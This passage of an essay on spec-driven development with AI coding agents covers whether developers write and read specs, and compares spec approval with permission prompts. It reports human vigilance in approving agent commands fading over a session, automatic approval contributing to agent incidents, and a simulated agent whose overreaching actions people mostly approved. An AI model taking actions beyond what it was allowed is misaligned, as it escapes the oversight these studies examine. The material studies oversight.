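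Longer descriptions do not necessarily make changes easier to review. In the same survey, descriptions that lacked context had become less common, perhaps because agents write fuller ones, yet 42% of respondents said they spent extra time on poorly explained changes more often than before, while 25% said they did so less often. An inaccurate explanation may be worse than none. According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), agents' pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge when the description badly misstated the code. Only 1.7% of these pull requests had this problem, and other faults in the same changes may have caused part of the delay.

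*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which showing reviewers AI-written fixes alongside the change lengthened reviews by more than 5%. Reviews no longer took longer when Meta showed the fixes only to whoever wrote the change. The extra reading in the trial was not a spec, but a team could likewise show reviewers only the acceptance criteria and leave the design notes to the author.

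Another group at Meta built a tool that infers the author's intent from the conversation with the agent, then shows where the code departs from it. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) report that showing these departures reduced the mismatch between intent and code by a further 5.76 points. This supports the idea that a record of intent makes mistakes easier to find, but they did not measure reviewers' time. The tool also infers the intent after the agent has written the code, so nobody has approved it in advance.

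Reviewing the spec instead of the code would save the most effort. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that an agent can always regenerate the code. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes doing this for a change to 189 files, which no human reviewed. But in half of the failed tests that Chen and colleagues traced in the SpecFirst experiment, the spec was right and the code did something else, so a reviewer who read only the spec would have approved the faulty code.

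Reviewers seem to know that they need evidence from running the program. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time each takes. Running the code ranked about one place higher on average when AI had written the change. Acceptance tests can replace some of that work. For the reset link, a reviewer who trusts the tests at 29 and 31 minutes doesn't have to try an old link by hand, and can spend that time on what the tests don't cover, such as whether a second request should cancel the first link.

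## Whether developers adopt the requirement, trim it or bypass it

A spec can prevent a defect or shorten a review only if someone writes it before the code and reads it before approving it, and both steps are easy to skip. The fullest account of what developers do comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who combined their 21 interviews with 99 Reddit posts and comments on spec-driven development (SDD) and the files of 266 active public repositories. Eight of the interviewees had released an SDD tool, and the other 13 used someone else's tool or their own workflow. People who volunteer for an hour's interview about specs probably care about them more than most developers do, so the interviews are likely to overstate how closely developers follow the practice.

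### Specs for large features, seldom for repairs

Most of these developers used SDD for only part of their work. They commonly skipped it for small changes, bug fixes, prototypes and one-off scripts. A Reddit poster warned that anyone who uses a framework for smaller changes is "going to have a bad time". Developers also skipped it for urgent work. One said that when a live system needs an emergency repair, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow".

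The repositories show a similar pattern. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 82% of specs describe new features and 16.5% describe bug fixes, based on a language model's labels for 1,000 specs. Some describe both. Work on young projects is largely new features, so part of this gap would exist even if developers wrote a spec for every change.

Agarwal and colleagues also list which participants said what, so readers can compare the people who use the tools with the people who build them. Not every participant raised every topic.

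| What participants described | Tool users (13) | Tool makers (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to write a spec by the size or complexity of the task | 6 | 2 |
| Decide by risk or uncertainty | 3 | 4 |
| Read specs in full | 3 | 4 |
| Read specs in part | 6 | 1 |
| Leave the review mainly to other agents | 4 | 1 |

The makers' way of deciding is closer to the break-even condition, because the cost of a late defect depends on what a change touches, and size is a poor guide to that. A developer who goes by size would skip the spec for a one-line change to the expiry time of password-reset links, even though a mistake there could leave old links working.

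Each participant decided for themselves when a change needed a spec, and none described a rule that their whole team followed. This causes problems later for teams that keep their specs, because fixes made without a spec leave the existing ones out of date. One developer pointed out that even a small change "might be related to 10 other features".

Some teams may also try specs once and stop. Of repositories with at least ten stars and files from a known SDD tool, 29.9% had at most one commit that touched a spec. Developers sometimes combine many edits into one commit, so not all of these are abandoned trials.

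### Approval without a full reading

Ten of the 13 tool users read specs only in part or left the review mainly to other agents. This is more worrying because in the most common workflow, which ten participants followed, the agent works with little supervision once a person approves the spec. Reviewing the spec is that person's main chance to stop a mistake, yet only three of the ten who followed this workflow read it in full.

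In the repositories, 98.3% of spec files had a single author. Nobody had left an inline comment on any spec in 210 of the 266 projects, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments in the rest. People started only 112 comment threads, in 31 projects. These counts exclude any discussion in meetings or chat, and anyone who read a spec and agreed with it without commenting.

Reading only part of a specification can be sensible if that part includes the problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria. These express what the team wants, while much of the rest is background for the agent. Of the eleven participants who set or checked acceptance criteria or tests themselves, two described verifying the agent's work as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that developers who trim the process should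 keep the criteria.

Developers also trimmed the tools. Only two of the 21 used one with its default settings. The rest extended an existing tool or built their own, and the six who described switching had moved to tools that were lighter, more open or easier to customise.

### What people say they gain

Eighteen of the 21 participants said specs made agents' work more reliable. Tool users described less debugging and rework, and said agents could finish larger or longer tasks with less supervision. Nine said working on a spec made their intent clearer or exposed something they had not yet decided. One tool maker asks "is that what I want?" while reading the agent's draft.

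In three organisations, specs also helped people in different jobs understand each other. A product owner told one participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing." Developer-only teams noticed a smaller benefit or none.

Complaints were nearly as common. Fourteen participants objected to the cost of tokens and ten to the extra time. Seven reported faster delivery, but participants tended to credit AI rather than specs. The team that needed two to three times the tokens and twice the time concluded after months of use, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Few teams could prove such an improvement, so this team's failure to do so is weak evidence that specs did nothing. The favourable reports are also weak evidence, because participants could not separate the effect of specs from that of better models.

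Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from making the developer think before delegating, rather than from giving the agent a document. If so, planning in any form would help, including the plan modes built into coding agents. It would also explain why experienced users trim the process, since someone who has already thought a change through loses little by skipping the document. Skipping it does more harm to colleagues who later need to know what the change was meant to do.

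### Specs that satisfy the rule on paper

*Is This Code Mine?*, the study of 18 student projects, describes a software course assignment that required students to write a dated spec for each part of the system before its code. Each pair had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with AI agents and publish it, for 30% of the final grade.

On paper, most students complied. Seventeen of the 18 projects had the required folder of specs, and 86% of all specs listed acceptance criteria. The projects' histories are less reassuring:

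- In one project, 13 of the 17 specs were eight-word placeholders that promised, "Details will be added here." The students committed them on the first day and never filled them in.
- Two projects committed every spec together with code. Across all projects, 14% of specs arrived this way.
- One team had no specs until the day of the deadline, when it had an agent write them and gave them earlier dates.
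- Students revised only 12% of specs after they had started to implement them.

*Is This Code Mine?* also reports that only 39% of the added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing spec. This figure makes the class look worse than it was, because three teams had padded their projects with generated code to reach the size target and their lines dominate the total. In the median project, the share was about 79%.

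A well-structured spec is poor evidence that a person has decided anything. Of the specs that agents had committed, 91% had acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of those whose origin the students had not declared. Yet some of the agents' specs had needed very little human thought. One prompt read "you can write the spec", and another used 66 words to request a spec for every part of an application. Only a third of the students agreed that the specification was truly theirs, and about half agreed that it described the system they wanted.

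Several students blamed their loss of control on the deadline and the size target. Few professional teams have to produce 100,000 lines in a week, and professionals have to keep working with the system afterwards. But they have deadlines too, and an agent can fill in a template for them just as quickly.

### Why willingness runs out

Research on workplace security offers an explanation. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the effort of complying against the benefit to themselves and the company. Most will accept a limited amount of effort that brings them nothing, which is their compliance budget. Each demand uses up part of it, and once it is gone, people take the easier way even if they know the rule and agree with its purpose.

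All demands on a developer draw on the same budget of patience. Many reviewers already feel drained, and a developer who has spent the morning reviewing pull requests has less patience left for a spec. Deadlines shrink the budget further, which is consistent with both the emergency repairs and the student projects. Reminding developers that specs are important does not reduce the effort each one takes.

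Grudin (1988) argued in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* that software for groups often fails because the people who have to do extra work are not the ones who benefit. For example, when a shared calendar schedules meetings automatically, everyone has to keep it up to date, but the manager who calls the meetings benefits most.

Agarwal and colleagues apply this to specs. One person writes the spec, later teammates and agents benefit from it, and whoever pays for the tokens may never see the rework it prevents. This could be why some individuals kept using specs while their teams resisted. Of seven participants who had introduced SDD to others on their own initiative, four reported inertia. One said, "For me, it was successful, because I enjoyed it," but added that the whole team needs to switch. Of four participants whose organisation had adopted SDD as a process, one reported inertia.

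Grudin's argument applies less well to specs than to the calendar, because developers benefit immediately if writing a spec clarifies their own thinking. That benefit is largest for an unfamiliar feature. When a developer already understands a small fix, nearly all the benefit goes to other people, and developers skip the spec most often in these cases.

### What developers say and what they do

Most of this evidence comes from people's descriptions of their own habits, which may be inaccurate. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) monitored 2,443 developers over two and a half years with a plug-in for their programming environments. The developers believed they spent about half their time on testing, but the plug-in recorded about a quarter. Half of them did no testing in those environments, and few practised test-driven development. The plug-in did not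 record tests that ran elsewhere, such as on a company's build server, so it understated testing somewhat. Even so, developers whose team asks whether they read the specs will probably overstate how much they do.

Nobody seems to have monitored spec approval in the same way. The nearest substitute is research on permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks to run a command or change a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about these prompts and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Seventy percent said they paid close attention, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default.

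Their reasons resemble those for skipping specs. A third of them had become less careful as the requests grew familiar. Some blamed deadlines, and others blamed the number of prompts. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. But 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To test this more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate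 was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A limited budget would produce this decline, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the faster clickers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

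People rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. A developer who stops writing specs might likewise be supervising the agent in another way.

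Switching off the prompts contributes to some incidents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 (28%). This is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. The two figures come from different groups of users, so comparing them cannot establish whether automatic approval makes an incident more likely.

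### How far the comparison with permission prompts holds

Approving a spec has advantages over approving a command. A spec arrives once per change, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the developer wanted, whereas permission prompts can arrive hundreds of times a session and some show a command whose effect is hard to work out. Anthropic's own figures suggest these differences matter, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests.

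The 39% is encouraging for specification-first oversight, but a team should not expect the same rate if plans are compulsory. Many users probably see a plan because they asked for one, likely for a difficult task. A rejection may also mean only that the user wanted a small adjustment. If every typo fix came with a plan, people would have less reason to read each one, and they might start approving plans the way they approve permission prompts.

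Letting people set rules in advance does not guarantee better decisions either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who could write standing rules beforehand mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision until the agent was running. Their rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model, and people approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. A vague spec also puts off decisions. If the spec for the reset link requires only "a reasonable expiry time", the developer can approve it without deciding how long the link should last, and the agent will choose.

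### When people pay the alignment tax

People may not use a safeguard if they lose too much by using it, and the term "alignment tax" reflects this concern. In a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano described two responses: reduce the tax, or make people more willing to accept it. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the tax as a drop in scores on some standard language tests after they trained a model to be more helpful. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

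A model's developer does this kind of training once, before release. Specification-first oversight requires extra work from individual programmers on every change, so it depends far more on their continued willingness to do it.

A mandate can make developers write specs, but the student projects show that it achieves little if nobody reads them. Agarwal and colleagues' interviews suggest that organisational adoption and group review help. Of the four participants whose organisations had adopted SDD as a process, three read specs in full, compared with two of the seven who had introduced it themselves. Those who read in full typically worked where product managers, senior engineers or tech leads reviewed specs together, which makes it harder to submit a placeholder.

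*Is This Code Mine?* recommends enforcing the process with software. An automatic check can reject code submitted without a spec or at the same time as its spec. This would have blocked the late specs in the student projects but not the placeholders. A minimum length would not help much, since an agent can pad a spec to any length. A person has to judge whether a spec has any real content.

Defaults work on people who never change their settings, but people are more likely to change a default that keeps interrupting them. Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action by default, yet 62% of its users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default on its individual and team plans. Pausing for one spec per feature interrupts developers much less than pausing for every command,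 so it is more likely to last as a default.

**Risk tiers** require a spec only where a failure would do serious damage. Developers already do something similar with permission prompts when they check deletions more carefully than requests to read a file. They do it less consistently with specs, where many judge by size instead of risk.

Agents already do most of the drafting, which reduces the time and effort that writing specs adds, but they have not made reading them any faster. The median Spec Kit spec in the repositories has 1,286 words, which takes a little over five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The median spec for an open change in OpenSpec has 334 words and takes less than a minute and a half. Judging whether the content is right takes longer, and both tools also produce design and task documents. Several tool users found long agent-written specs tiring, so easier drafting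 can backfire if it makes the documents longer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour first and marking any change to the acceptance criteria, so that a reviewer can find the important parts quickly.

Participants who bought their own tokens worried most about the cost. An employer can take on that expense, but employees still have to read the specifications.

### One rule for every change, or only for risky ones

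The break-even condition supports requiring specs only for some changes. Requiring one for a cosmetic fix also leaves developers with less patience for the spec on the next login change, and it teaches them that the rule is a formality.

A uniform rule has advantages that this calculation leaves out. Under a selective rule, someone has to decide which changes are risky, often the same hurried developer who would have to write the spec. Small changes can affect distant features, so even an honest judgement will sometimes be wrong. If every change has a spec, the standing description of the system also stays more complete, and an automatic check needs no exceptions. Newcomers don't have to learn an unwritten threshold that varies between colleagues.

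The choice between a uniform and a selective rule depends on how well a team recognises risky changes and how quickly careful reading turns into skimming. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes 20 changes a week, of which four could do serious harm. Checking a spec properly takes six minutes, and the developer is willing to spend an hour a week on it. Under a uniform rule, checking all 20 specs properly would take two hours, so each gets only three minutes. Under a selective rule, the developer marks eight changes as risky, including three of the four that are, and checks those eight properly in 48 minutes. The selective rule catches more serious mistakes if a three-minute reading finds less than three-quarters of what a six-minute reading would. If the developer recognises only two of the four, the threshold falls to half.

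No study has measured how much people miss when they read a spec in a hurry. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command fell by about two-thirds over a long session. If vigilance falls similarly when people review specs, requiring a full document for every change would waste much of the attention they spend on it.

A team can keep most of the advantages of both by requiring only one acceptance criterion for every change, such as "a link sent 31 minutes ago must fail", as long as a person has written or approved it. For a bug report, this would take about as much effort as stating what the software should do instead, which was the missing detail that hurt agents' performance most in the RealSWE experiment. The team would require a full spec only for changes to parts of the system it has listed in advance, such as login, payments and personal data. The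 location of the changed files can trigger that requirement automatically, so nobody has to judge the risk under pressure.

Emergency repairs need a separate path, because developers will skip the normal process for them even if the rules forbid it. The team could allow the repair to go first and keep the ticket open until someone has added the criterion and corrected the standing spec. A few changes would then be written without prior approval, but the team would have a visible list of these exceptions. If the list grows every week, the requirement is probably more demanding than developers will accept.
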